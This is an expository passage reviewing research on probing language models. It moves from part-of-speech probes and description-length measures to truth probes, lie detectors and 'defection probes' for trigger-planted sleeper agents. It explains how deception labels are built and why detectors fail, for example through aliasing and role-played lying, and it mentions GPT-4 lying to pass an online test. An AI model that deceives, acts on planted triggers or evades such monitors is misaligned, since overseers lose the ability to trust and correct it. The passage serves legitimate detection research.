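Without a probe, the message would take 100 bits. Even if both probes were equally accurate on new text after training on all 100 labels, the code for B would still be almost three times as long, because B's probe took longer to learn. The online code effectively summarizes the learning curve. Zhang and Bowman were also looking at the learning curve when they cut their training data to 1% and saw the untrained network fall behind.

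Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech data, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Accuracies are in percent and code lengths in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Online code, real | Online code, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

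On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the control labels than on the real ones, yet the control labels took far more bits to send. The accuracies aren't wrong, strictly speaking, though Voita and Titov present this as a case where description length is correct and accuracy is not. Layer 0 has no context, so a probe there can't tell the noun "walk" from the verb, but the layer contains all the information needed to predict a label that depends only on the word. Description length also includes the bits needed to learn thousands of unrelated labels one by one.

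The variational code, which gave similar totals, also removes units that the probe doesn't need. On layer 1, it cut the probe's two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real task and to 272 and 260 for the control. Hewitt and Liang had to search for a suitably narrow probe by hand, whereas here training determined the size.

The description-length results were also stable. Across ten probe designs on layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight, but the real labels had the shorter code in all ten. Changing the random seed reversed the order of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy but not by code length. The two codes agreed closely here, although *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which still uses description-length probes, cites earlier work in which online coding gave much tighter estimates.

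Description length shares some weaknesses of selectivity. The control code grows from 302,000 to 717,000 bits between layers 0 and 2, most likely because individual words become harder to recognise, so, like the control score, it depends on the representation. The comparison with untrained networks is also less striking than it first appears. On a larger set of part-of-speech labels, a probe on ELMo's first layer reached 97.8% accuracy with a code of 192,000 bits, compared with 95.7% and 294,000 bits when the weights above the word vectors were random. Training therefore shortened the code by about a third, but it also roughly halved the error rate, from 4.3% to 2.2%. Much of accuracy's apparent insensitivity comes from treating a two-point difference near 100% as small.

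### Accuracy against complexity

A description length adds the bits needed to encode the probe to the bits needed to correct its errors, so someone has to decide how to count the bits for the probe. In the variational code, that count depends on a prior, a probability distribution over weights that Alice and Bob fix in advance. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) objected that a researcher can always choose a prior that favours a particular kind of probe. They proposed measuring accuracy and complexity separately and plotting one against the other.

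The paper abandons the advice, published six months earlier, to use the strongest probe. Tiago Pimentel was a lead author of both papers. It argues that choosing the most accurate probe is ordinary work on part-of-speech tagging and reveals nothing about the representation. But choosing the simplest probe also gives absurd results. A "one-hot" vector, which has a separate position for every word in the vocabulary, beats BERT when the probe is simple enough, because the task depends mostly on word identity, and no representation makes that easier to read.

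A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes for a representation form a frontier, and the area under it, the Pareto hypervolume, summarises how accurate probes on that representation can be across all levels of complexity. Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1, and the best probes on one representation reach 80% accuracy at complexity 0.2 and 90% at 0.6. The area is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.68. A representation that allows 95% accuracy, but only at complexity 0.8, has an area of 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19.

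For linear probes, the researchers measured complexity by the rank or size of the weight matrix. For probes with hidden layers, they shuffled the labels of individual words in the text and measured how many of the shuffled labels the probe could memorise. Unlike in a control task, a word could get a new label each time it occurred, so they scored the probe on its training data.

When probe complexity was measured by the size of the weight matrix, fastText and one-hot vectors outperformed BERT at every level of complexity for parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues attributed this result to the task. A dictionary that looked up each word's label in the training data was right 86% of the time in English, which left little for context to add. They switched to a harder task, in which the probe had to find the word that every other word in the sentence depends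 on. BERT's hypervolume in English was then 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText and 0.39 for random word vectors. BERT also scored highest in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but was slightly behind in Marathi, 0.25 to 0.27.

An encoding claim can fail because the task is too easy, even with a well-chosen probe. The method still depends on which measure of complexity is used, and Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues called that choice "a very open problem". Limiting a probe's weights restricts what it can represent, while penalising large weights only makes some solutions less likely, and the two can rank probes differently.

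### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed the definition of information instead. They begin by choosing a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is whatever the best member of that family leaves:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[R](T)\right]$$

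$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$$

The symbol "inf" means the lowest value that members of the family can reach or approach, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ is the uncertainty when they receive no input. Usable information equals mutual information if the family contains every possible function, and becomes a version of $R^2$ if the family contains only linear predictions with a fixed Gaussian error.

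The earlier arrangement of words that a linear probe could not separate, with verbs at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and nouns at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), shows what the definition changes. The position determines the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But no linear probe does better than giving both labels a probability of one half, so the information usable by linear probes is 0 bits. If a layer of the network then does what the probe's two hidden units did earlier, turning verbs into 2 and nouns into 0, a linear probe can predict the correct labels with probabilities arbitrarily close to 1. The usable information rises to 1 bit, although the layer only processed information that was already present.

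Usable information therefore violates the data-processing inequality, which makes it a much better match for Alain and Bengio's finding that linear probes improved from layer to layer. It also precisely defines "makes easily available". *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) still uses the definition, and notes that a highly nonlinear representation can have high mutual information but little usable information.

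Limiting the family also has a statistical advantage. Mutual information is hard to estimate for vectors with many dimensions. For usable information, Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the estimation error that typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples and is looser for richer families. However, usable information doesn't measure how many examples a probe needs. Two representations can have the same usable information even if a probe needs a hundred times as much data to learn from one as from the other. The length of an online code would reflect that difference.

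### Conditional probing

Hewitt and colleagues used this theory to fix a problem with baselines. The usual method subtracts a baseline's score from the representation's score, which penalises a representation for lacking information that the baseline has.

In the three-word language, a representation could reveal the part of speech of "walk" and be blank for "dog" and "eat". By itself it would provide half a bit, the same as word identity, so the difference between them would be zero. If "walk" made up only a fifth of the text, the representation would provide 0.2 bits and word identity 0.8, a difference of −0.6. Yet in both cases the representation would contain all the information about part of speech that the word itself doesn't provide.

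Conditional probing gives the baseline $B$ to both probes:

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B; R]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; \mathbf{0}])$$

One probe gets the baseline and the representation side by side, and the other gets the baseline and a row of zeros. The result in the example is 0.5 bits, or 0.2 when "walk" is rare. In theory, Pimentel and colleagues' gain measures the same kind of quantity, because a perfect probe could always recover the word from the activation. But in practice they used the usual method of training separate probes on BERT and fastText and subtracting one result from the other, which is why BERT's gain could be negative.

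Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes to revisit which ELMo layer is better for parts of speech, with the word vectors of layer 0 as the baseline. On a coarse set of tags, subtracting the baseline's score gave the first layer 0.20 bits and the second 0.16, while conditional probing gave them 0.22 and 0.20. On a finer set of tags, conditional probing reduced the first layer's lead from 0.04 bits to 0.01. The smaller leads support Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that much of the first layer's advantage came from easier access to word identity. But the first layer is still slightly ahead, so the results don't support the reversal Hewitt and Liang found with selectivity.

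In RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, the ordinary method showed part-of-speech information fading in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word vectors faded. For names of people and places and for sentiment, the pattern was the same whichever baseline method was used.

### How powerful should a probe be?

Much of the disagreement about probe capacity came from researchers asking different questions. The strongest probe is best for estimating the total information in a representation, but the data-processing argument already makes that total uninteresting. Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much of a score came from the probe, so they favoured probes that memorise poorly. Voita and Titov thought researchers could largely stop worrying about probe design because excess complexity would lengthen the code. Hewitt and colleagues partly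 disagreed, because researchers still have to choose which probes to train. They treat the family of probes as a hypothesis about how the network stores a property. They hold that this choice must be made for reasons outside the theory, and they don't recommend a particular family.

On this view, a linear probe tests whether a property is encoded linearly, and some properties may not be. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues cite evidence that BERT often stores a word's position in the sentence along a spiral. A linear probe could understate such information, while a more flexible probe could recover it without revealing its shape. Comparing several families of probes would be more informative than arguing for one.

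The dispute was never really settled. By 2021 hardly anyone involved still defended accuracy alone as evidence of encoding, but researchers had not agreed on a measure of complexity or a family of probes. Belinkov describes the competing recommendations without choosing between them. He also describes ways to avoid the choice, such as inferring grammar directly from a model's attention weights without training a probe, or having the probe learn which of the model's own weights to switch off. The choice matters much less to people building detectors.

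### Information the model does not use

None of these methods shows that a model uses the information a probe extracts. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, treats bearing information and using it as separate conditions for representing a property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses information by removing it from the model's final activations. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they checked whether BERT could still predict words. Removing detailed part-of-speech information cut its accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 56.5%, so BERT probably relies on that information. For the beginnings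 of phrases, a probe reached 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% from guessing, yet removing the information slightly raised word-prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%. BERT may have used it in an earlier layer, but its final prediction step apparently did not. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. This is weaker evidence than the phrase result, because six is a small sample and the number of deleted directions differed between properties, with 585 for parts of speech but only 36 for phrase beginnings.

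## How probes for truth became detectors, 2022 to 2025

Researchers used grammar probes to learn about the network, since nobody needed a probe to find the verbs in a sentence. But if a model's activations separate true statements from false ones, a probe could also catch the model's false statements, perhaps even ones that people can't check. Researchers who began probing for truth in 2022 and 2023 often claimed in the same paper that a model encodes truth and that a probe can detect false statements, sometimes based on the same score.

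### Looking for truth without labels

A model trained to imitate people also learns their mistakes, and one trained on human ratings may produce errors that the raters can't spot. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to recover what such a model internally represents as true, even when its output is false. They trained a probe without labels, because people can't label statements whose truth they can't judge.

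Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into a contrastive pair. For "Are cats mammals?", one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". The researchers run the model on both texts. They then subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply pick up the last word. A linear probe gives each text a probability $p$ of being true, and training minimises

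$$L = \left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

Here $x^+$ is the "Yes" text and $x^-$ the "No" text. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second penalises a probe that always outputs 0.5. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and with 0.5 for both, it is 0.25. The loss doesn't determine whether a high output means "true" or "false", so Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test data and kept the more accurate one. That step used labels, although they described a way to avoid it in principle.

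Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate. Choosing the answer to which the model assigned the higher probability, after correcting for its bias towards one answer, was 67.2% accurate, and a linear probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. A simpler unsupervised method, which used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most, reached 70.1%.

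The researchers put wrongly answered questions before the prompts to separate what a model knows from what it outputs. Most models were largely unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations therefore seem to contain right answers even when the model outputs wrong ones. But according to a footnote, correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so UnifiedQA's accuracy may have fallen because the added text was unfamiliar input. CCS also kept its accuracy only on activations from the part of the network that reads the prompt. On activations from the part that produces the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

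Burns and colleagues acknowledged that CCS "just finds a direction", and asked in what sense that direction was truth. Their main evidence was that a probe trained only on Amazon reviews transferred to other datasets, including ones with different answer words, with an average accuracy of 71.8%. They concluded that models may have a general representation related to truth. The 71.8% is also a detection result, because it measures how well the probe works on unfamiliar questions. Burns and colleagues suggested lie detection as a future test, but had not tried it because they knew of no suitable experiment.

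Transfer rules out a probe that has only learned which answer is more common in one dataset. It is weaker evidence against a probe that measures how well the last word fits the text before it, since that would also carry over from product reviews to film reviews. Training without labels removed the old worry that a probe memorises its labels, but it did not specify which difference between the two texts the probe should find.

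### True and false statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, returned to labeled data. They compiled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and companies. For most topics, they made false sentences by substituting a value from another row of a table, so that "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" became "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained a probe with three hidden layers on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

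On Meta's OPT-6.7b, the probe averaged 71.0% accuracy at the best layer. The same classifier on BERT's activations got 54.3%, and asking OPT directly, with five labelled examples in the prompt, got 53.7%. Comparing a sentence's probability after "It is true that" with its probability after "It is false that" got 55.9%. On LLaMA-2-7b, also from Meta, the probe's average rose to 83%.

Azaria and Mitchell argued that testing on a new topic forces the probe to extract the model's "internal belief". They also proposed running the probe alongside a model to mark or delete its false statements. The gap of almost 17 points over BERT is decent evidence of encoding, although BERT is older and smaller and may lack many of the facts. But a probe with 71% accuracy on a balanced set gets 29 statements in 100 wrong, which is far too many for a detector that deletes statements automatically.

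The labels also don't justify the word "lying" in the title, since they only mark statements as true or false. Azaria and Mitchell give three reasons, none involving an attempt to deceive, why a model might produce a falsehood it could recognise as one. It may commit to an unlucky first few words, the probability of a correct answer may be split among many phrasings while that of a wrong answer is concentrated in one, or it may pick an unlikely word at random.

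Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested the methods of Azaria and Mitchell and of Burns and colleagues, and found that both "fail to generalize in very basic ways". The tests used the 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, according to *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a shorter account of the same work. One failure was on sentences containing the word "not". A probe that had learned to measure how strongly the things named in a sentence go together would correctly accept "Paris is in France" and reject "Paris is in Japan". But it would also accept "Paris is not in France", because Paris and France still go together just as strongly. Such a probe would score well on Azaria and Mitchell's data because the false sentences contain borrowed facts.

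Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons, even if language models do have beliefs. Consistency under negation isn't enough to identify truth, because other properties have it too. For example, "most people believe this" would get nearly the same answers as "this is true" on a list of simple facts.

### Truth or likely text?

Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave the most careful reply in *The Geometry of Truth*. They asked whether models have a single representation of truth across topics and sentence structures. They limited "truth" to the factual accuracy of simple statements and explicitly excluded deception. Their datasets contained statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with versions that used "not", "and" and "or".

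In "The Geometry of Truth" (2023), Marks and Tegmark first looked for the activations most likely to carry information about whether a statement is true. They gave LLaMA-2 models the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true. They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", copied individual activations from that run into the original one, and checked which of them pushed the answer towards "TRUE". The activations at the end of the statement, including the full stop, had a large effect, so they trained their probes there.

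Marks and Tegmark's most useful control tested whether their probes were tracking likely text instead of truth. LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the statement false. Truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63 across the negated city statements and 0.85 across the ordinary ones. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on non-factual text whose last word was either very likely or fairly unlikely. Those probes did worse than chance at identifying true statements on datasets where likely statements tended to be false.

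Probes trained on number comparisons using both "larger" and "smaller" scored over 95% on Spanish translations in the two larger models. This is much stronger evidence for a general truth direction than success on another list of cities. But the results also partly confirmed Levinstein and Herrmann's objection. Adding negated city statements to the training data improved transfer, mostly because the probes then did better on negated statements about Spanish words. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated along opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller", while in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated along the same direction.

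Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the models use these directions. They added a probe's direction to the activations for false statements, or subtracted it for true ones, and measured how much the model's answer changed. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference-of-means direction trained on city statements and their negations scored 0.85 for false statements and 0.97 for true ones. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, scored 0.33 and 0.52, although both probes classified the statements about equally well.

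The direction from the likely-text data was also surprisingly effective, at 0.70 and 0.54. This may be because the researchers tested these interventions on Spanish translations, where truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95. So changing the model's answer doesn't by itself show that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark acknowledged that they couldn't separate true statements from commonly believed ones either. They concluded that large enough models represent the truth of simple statements linearly. This is a claim about encoding, though they introduced the work with a case in which GPT-4 lied to a person to get past an online test.

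### From falsehood to dishonesty

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, published in the same month, made broader claims. Their method asks a model about the truthfulness of an answer, collects the activations, and applies PCA to the differences between pairs. They chose the layer and the sign of the resulting direction using a small number of labelled examples. The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The accuracies in percent for the chat versions of LLaMA-2 were:

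| Model size (parameters) | Most probable answer | Model rates each answer | Probe, over three training sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0–58.9 |
| 13 billion | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6–54.2 |
| 70 billion | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9–69.8 |

Zou and colleagues called this "compelling evidence" for a consistent internal concept of truthfulness, and said the low scores in the first column were largely due to dishonesty, meaning that the model gave answers it didn't believe. The second claim needs more support. A probe that picks better answers shows that the activations contain useful information, but a model that repeats a popular myth may only be continuing text in the usual way. Asking the model to rate the answers also recovered much of the difference in the two larger models, and for the 13-billion-parameter model it scored higher than one of the three probes.

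To build a lie detector, they then gave a model the same true statements with an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. The resulting direction separated held-out examples of the two with over 90% accuracy. Because the statements were true in both cases, the probe could have reached this score by detecting the instruction rather than a lie.

Zou and colleagues tested the detector on actual lies with a few worked examples. In one, a student who had earned a D− told the teacher the truth, and in another the student claimed a B+. The detector's score was higher for the lie. It also rose when the model only discussed lying, as in "say that I did better". Zou and colleagues took this as a sign that the detector identifies activity associated with lying, but someone using it to catch lies would count that rise as a false positive. They left a full evaluation to later work.

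"Representation Engineering" explained more clearly than most papers that a probe's accuracy shows only correlation. Strengthening or suppressing the activity a probe identifies tests whether it has a causal effect, removing it tests whether it is necessary, and restoring it after removal tests whether it is sufficient. When the paper applied some of these tests to probes for how desirable a situation is, logistic regression had the highest accuracy but almost no effect on the model's behaviour. In the cases tested, adding the paper's honesty direction made models tell the truth, and subtracting it made them lie.

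### The most prominent feature

At the end of 2023, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) showed that the CCS loss is not specific to knowledge. A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes–no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. The probe could output 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text when the number of letters is even, and the reverse when it is odd. The two outputs always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so both terms of the loss are zero, even though the outputs don't depend on which answer is true.

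The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can express every such feature, or that training would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The unsupervised probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to chance, 50%. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

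In a more realistic version, the prompt contained the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. The researchers pointed out that the probes might only have registered whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt, so the result does not show that they had found Alice's beliefs. According to the prompt, everyone copies Alice's answers, so her answer was also a natural continuation. In a subtler test, Alice never gave an opinion on the final example, but the prompt described her as someone who always answers wrongly about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answer, while the other unsupervised methods mostly still gave the correct one.

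These results are stronger evidence against the unsupervised method than against the encoding claim. Probes trained with labels worked well in every experiment, so the activations still contained the right answers. But labels are also a problem, because they record what people think is true rather than what the model represents as true.

Burns had already replied to this objection in 2022. He accepted that other features would satisfy the consistency conditions, but expected them to be few enough that researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubted this, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. Their argument seems plausible, though neither side had counted the features. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which builds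 on CCS, accepts that the most prominent feature left after normalisation may not be knowledge.

### Detecting planted behaviour

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied a similar technique to "sleeper agents", models that the company had trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt, and then to write insecure code or insult the user. They called their classifiers "defection probes" and meant them to predict when such a model would "defect", whereas earlier probing work had aimed to find out what a representation contains.

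The probes came from generic contrastive pairs, such as a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered once with "yes" and once with "no". None of the pairs included examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. The probes still ranked prompts that led to defection above harmless ones, with an AUROC above 99%. The method worked well across several base models, triggers, training methods and kinds of bad behaviour.

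MacDiarmid and colleagues explained the result by saying that the models represent upcoming defection linearly and very prominently, which supports a claim about detection with a claim about encoding. Which criticisms apply to a probe depends heavily on its purpose. Farquhar and colleagues had objected that truth probes find whatever is most prominent, but this tendency is useful for detecting defection if defection is the most prominent difference between prompts. It might not be so prominent in a model that nobody had trained to respond to a trigger. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, suggested that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. A commenter on *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* also cited a later finding that such probes don't generalise to unintended deception.

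Another reader asked, in the comments on *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, whether it would work just as well to ask the model if it was doing something dangerous. The researchers replied that they had mostly tested this in their earlier work on sleeper agents. The question was reasonable because a detector, unlike a claim about what a model encodes, has to compete with the easiest alternative.

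### From truth probes to lie detectors

Asking the model directly soon worked much better. It had barely beaten guessing when Azaria and Mitchell asked OPT-6.7b whether statements were true. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog in 2025 that newer models classified their own statements with an average AUROC of 0.82, even though researchers had trained some of them to lie. The best method, asking a model with additional honesty training, reached 0.88. Anthropic's researchers wrote that they had "found it tricky to make clear progress".

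Work on the encoding question continued. Azaria and Mitchell had argued that a model needs to register falsehood to predict what comes next, since a text that says the sun orbits the Earth will probably go on to call this a misconception. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, demonstrated one version of this in a one-layer model. They trained it on text that grouped true statements together and false statements together. The model first memorised individual facts and much later learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly, which improved its predictions. They found a similar pattern in ordinary language models. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, identified three flawed assumptions in earlier truth probes and proposed a probe that sorts statements into more than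 two classes.

But the usual name for a truth probe had become "lie detector". *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) describes lie detectors as truth probes trained to recognise when a model represents its own output as false. The term also appears in the title of *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) is subtitled "Towards Targeted Deception Detection". Other researchers built probes to monitor for things other than truth, such as high-stakes conversations and misuse of Google's Gemini models.

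*Is this lie detector really just a lie detector* gives a reason to monitor activations: a deceptive system can control its output, but its internal activity would probably be much harder to control precisely, just as a person taking a polygraph test can control their words more easily than their pulse. But a polygraph also responds to nerves, and a probe can similarly respond to things other than deception.

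Berger objects that deception doesn't require lying. In experiments on three open models, he found that some could reliably mislead without saying anything false. Even a probe that perfectly detects false statements would miss this kind of deception.

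## Where the labels for unsafe behaviour come from

The part-of-speech labels in early probing studies followed a fixed annotation scheme. Whether "walk" is a noun depends on the sentence and the scheme, not on any language model.

Whether a label such as "deceptive" is correct depends on what the model knew and intended. If a model gives the wrong date for a battle, anyone can check the date in a reference book. But the answer is a lie only if the model had the right date, and an attempt to deceive only if it aimed to make someone believe the wrong one. The text alone cannot establish either condition. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that this labelling problem is the main bottleneck in research on deception detectors, because testing a detector requires examples that are clearly deceptive or clearly honest.

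In strategic deception, a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Some animals deceive in simpler ways. A stick insect deceives predators with its body, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player's bluff is strategic because the player chooses it for its effect on what the other players will think. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, and then plays in the garden, is harder to classify, because it may only have learned that whining opens doors. One test is whether it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, so the right label depends partly on what the dog would do in other situations.

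We can guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and work out its beliefs from what it does. It's much less clear what a language model wants, if anything, and in a conversation it can act only by producing more text. If it contradicts itself, there may be no further behaviour to show which statement it believes. Researchers therefore label something they can observe or control instead, and hope that it coincides with deception.

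### Instructions to lie or be honest

The easiest method is to tell the model to lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* starts with two prompts, one asking the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world and the other a dishonest person. It inserts the same statement after both prompts, such as one about the blue whale, as if the model had written it. It leaves out the last five tokens so that the probe gets no information about whether the statement is true. Since everything else is identical, the label reflects only which instruction the model received.

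That is different from whether the model lied. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives a formula for how often the two agree when a model writes its own answers and has a reason to lie. If it lies at a rate $d_h$ under the honest instruction and $d_d$ under the dishonest one, and both are equally common, then

$$\text{agreement} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - d_h) + d_d\right]$$

Suppose a model lies 2% of the time when told to be honest and 70% of the time when told to lie. With equal numbers of each instruction, labels based on the instruction match the model's behaviour 84% of the time, so about one in six is wrong as a label for lying. When the response is inserted, the model didn't generate the answer being labelled. In one control, Jayabahu inserted responses that didn't answer the question, so none could be a lie, and probes still distinguished the two instructions.

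How well a probe detects deception depends heavily on the wording of the instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* trained 2,000 probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions (the prompt pair), the statements, the tokens the probe read and the layer. It scored each probe on 150 held-out answers from three deception datasets. The prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the statements 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0%.

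Their conclusion that the probes detect an intention to deceive, rather than the subject of the statements, goes further than the evidence. The instructions define the two classes, so changing them changes what the probe learns to separate, while changing the statements does not change the classes. The prompt pair would probably have the largest effect even if the probes detected only a persona or a style of instruction. The percentages also depend on which options the researchers tried, and they tried only three layers.

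Their practical advice, to match the prompts to the kind of deception of concern, has better support. Across ten datasets, the original prompts gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen using separate data, gave 0.721, and the best prompts for each dataset gave 0.797. The last figure is biased upward because the researchers picked those prompts using the same data they scored them on. When they split each dataset in half, the best of 16 prompt pairs on one half was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. They also built 16 datasets, each with one known type of deception. The probe whose prompts named that type beat the original probe on 12 of them but was among the top three on only 8, so naming a type of deception in the prompt doesn't reliably give the best probe for it.

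The original probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, on questions that pressured a model to lie about well-known facts. In one question, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks about software problems in the 737 MAX. The probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. The researchers suspected that the probe treats the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

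### When two labels agree in training

Jayabahu shows that training labels can cause a probe to score below chance, so such a score does not by itself show that the model has hidden or discarded the truth. In his experiment, the system prompt gives a model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the flag. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

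Each trial has a "truth" label, which is the flag itself, and an "action" label, which is the answer that the rules of the game require. (The action label doesn't depend on what the model actually answers.)

| User | Flag | Truth label | Action label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The truth and action labels are the same on every ally trial. A truth probe and an action probe trained only on allies therefore have the same training data and end up identical. Testing them on more allies can't show which property they track. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

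On rival trials, the labels are opposites. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Let $s_1$ be the probe's score on a random rival trial where the flag is 1, and $s_0$ its score on one where the flag is 0. For the truth label, the trials with a flag of 1 are the positives:

$$A_{\text{truth}} = P(s_1 > s_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_1 = s_0)$$

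For the action label, the positives and negatives swap places:

$$A_{\text{action}} = P(s_0 > s_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_1 = s_0)$$

One score must be higher than the other, or they must be equal, so these probabilities add up to one and

$$A_{\text{truth}} + A_{\text{action}} = 1$$

Suppose the probe gives scores of 0.2 and 0.6 to two rival trials with a flag of 1, and 0.5 and 0.9 to two with a flag of 0. A trial with a flag of 1 scores higher in only one of the four comparisons, 0.6 against 0.5. The probe's AUROC is therefore 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for action, so the same scores make it a bad truth probe and a fairly good action probe.

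This algebra doesn't determine which property a given probe will follow. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the test. A probe trained on allies had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rivals, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the flag was still easy to read from them despite the first probe's low score.

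The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels, because the second probe was also trained on about twice as many examples, including some with rivals. The system prompt also states the flag outright, so the probe may be detecting a retained copy of the prompt rather than anything like a belief. In a version where the model had to work out the flag by comparing two numbers, a probe trained on both groups stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. This is some evidence against simple copying, but none of the models tested deceived reliably in that version.

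Aliasing doesn't always make a probe fail. Two models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the flag was, yet probes trained on allies still scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on the models' rival trials. In another experiment, two probes were both perfect on held-out allies, but one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986 on the same rivals.

Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing explains the earlier score of 0.374, but the Boeing case looks similar, since the probe seemed to follow what the role required. Adding labelled deceptive examples to the training data separates truth from the required answer, but developers may have no such examples from a model they have never caught deceiving.

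### Role-play

Researchers can put a model in a scenario where lying would help, instead of asking it to lie. MASK, a benchmark for honesty under pressure, includes such scenarios. The label records that the model's answer contradicts a fact in the scenario.

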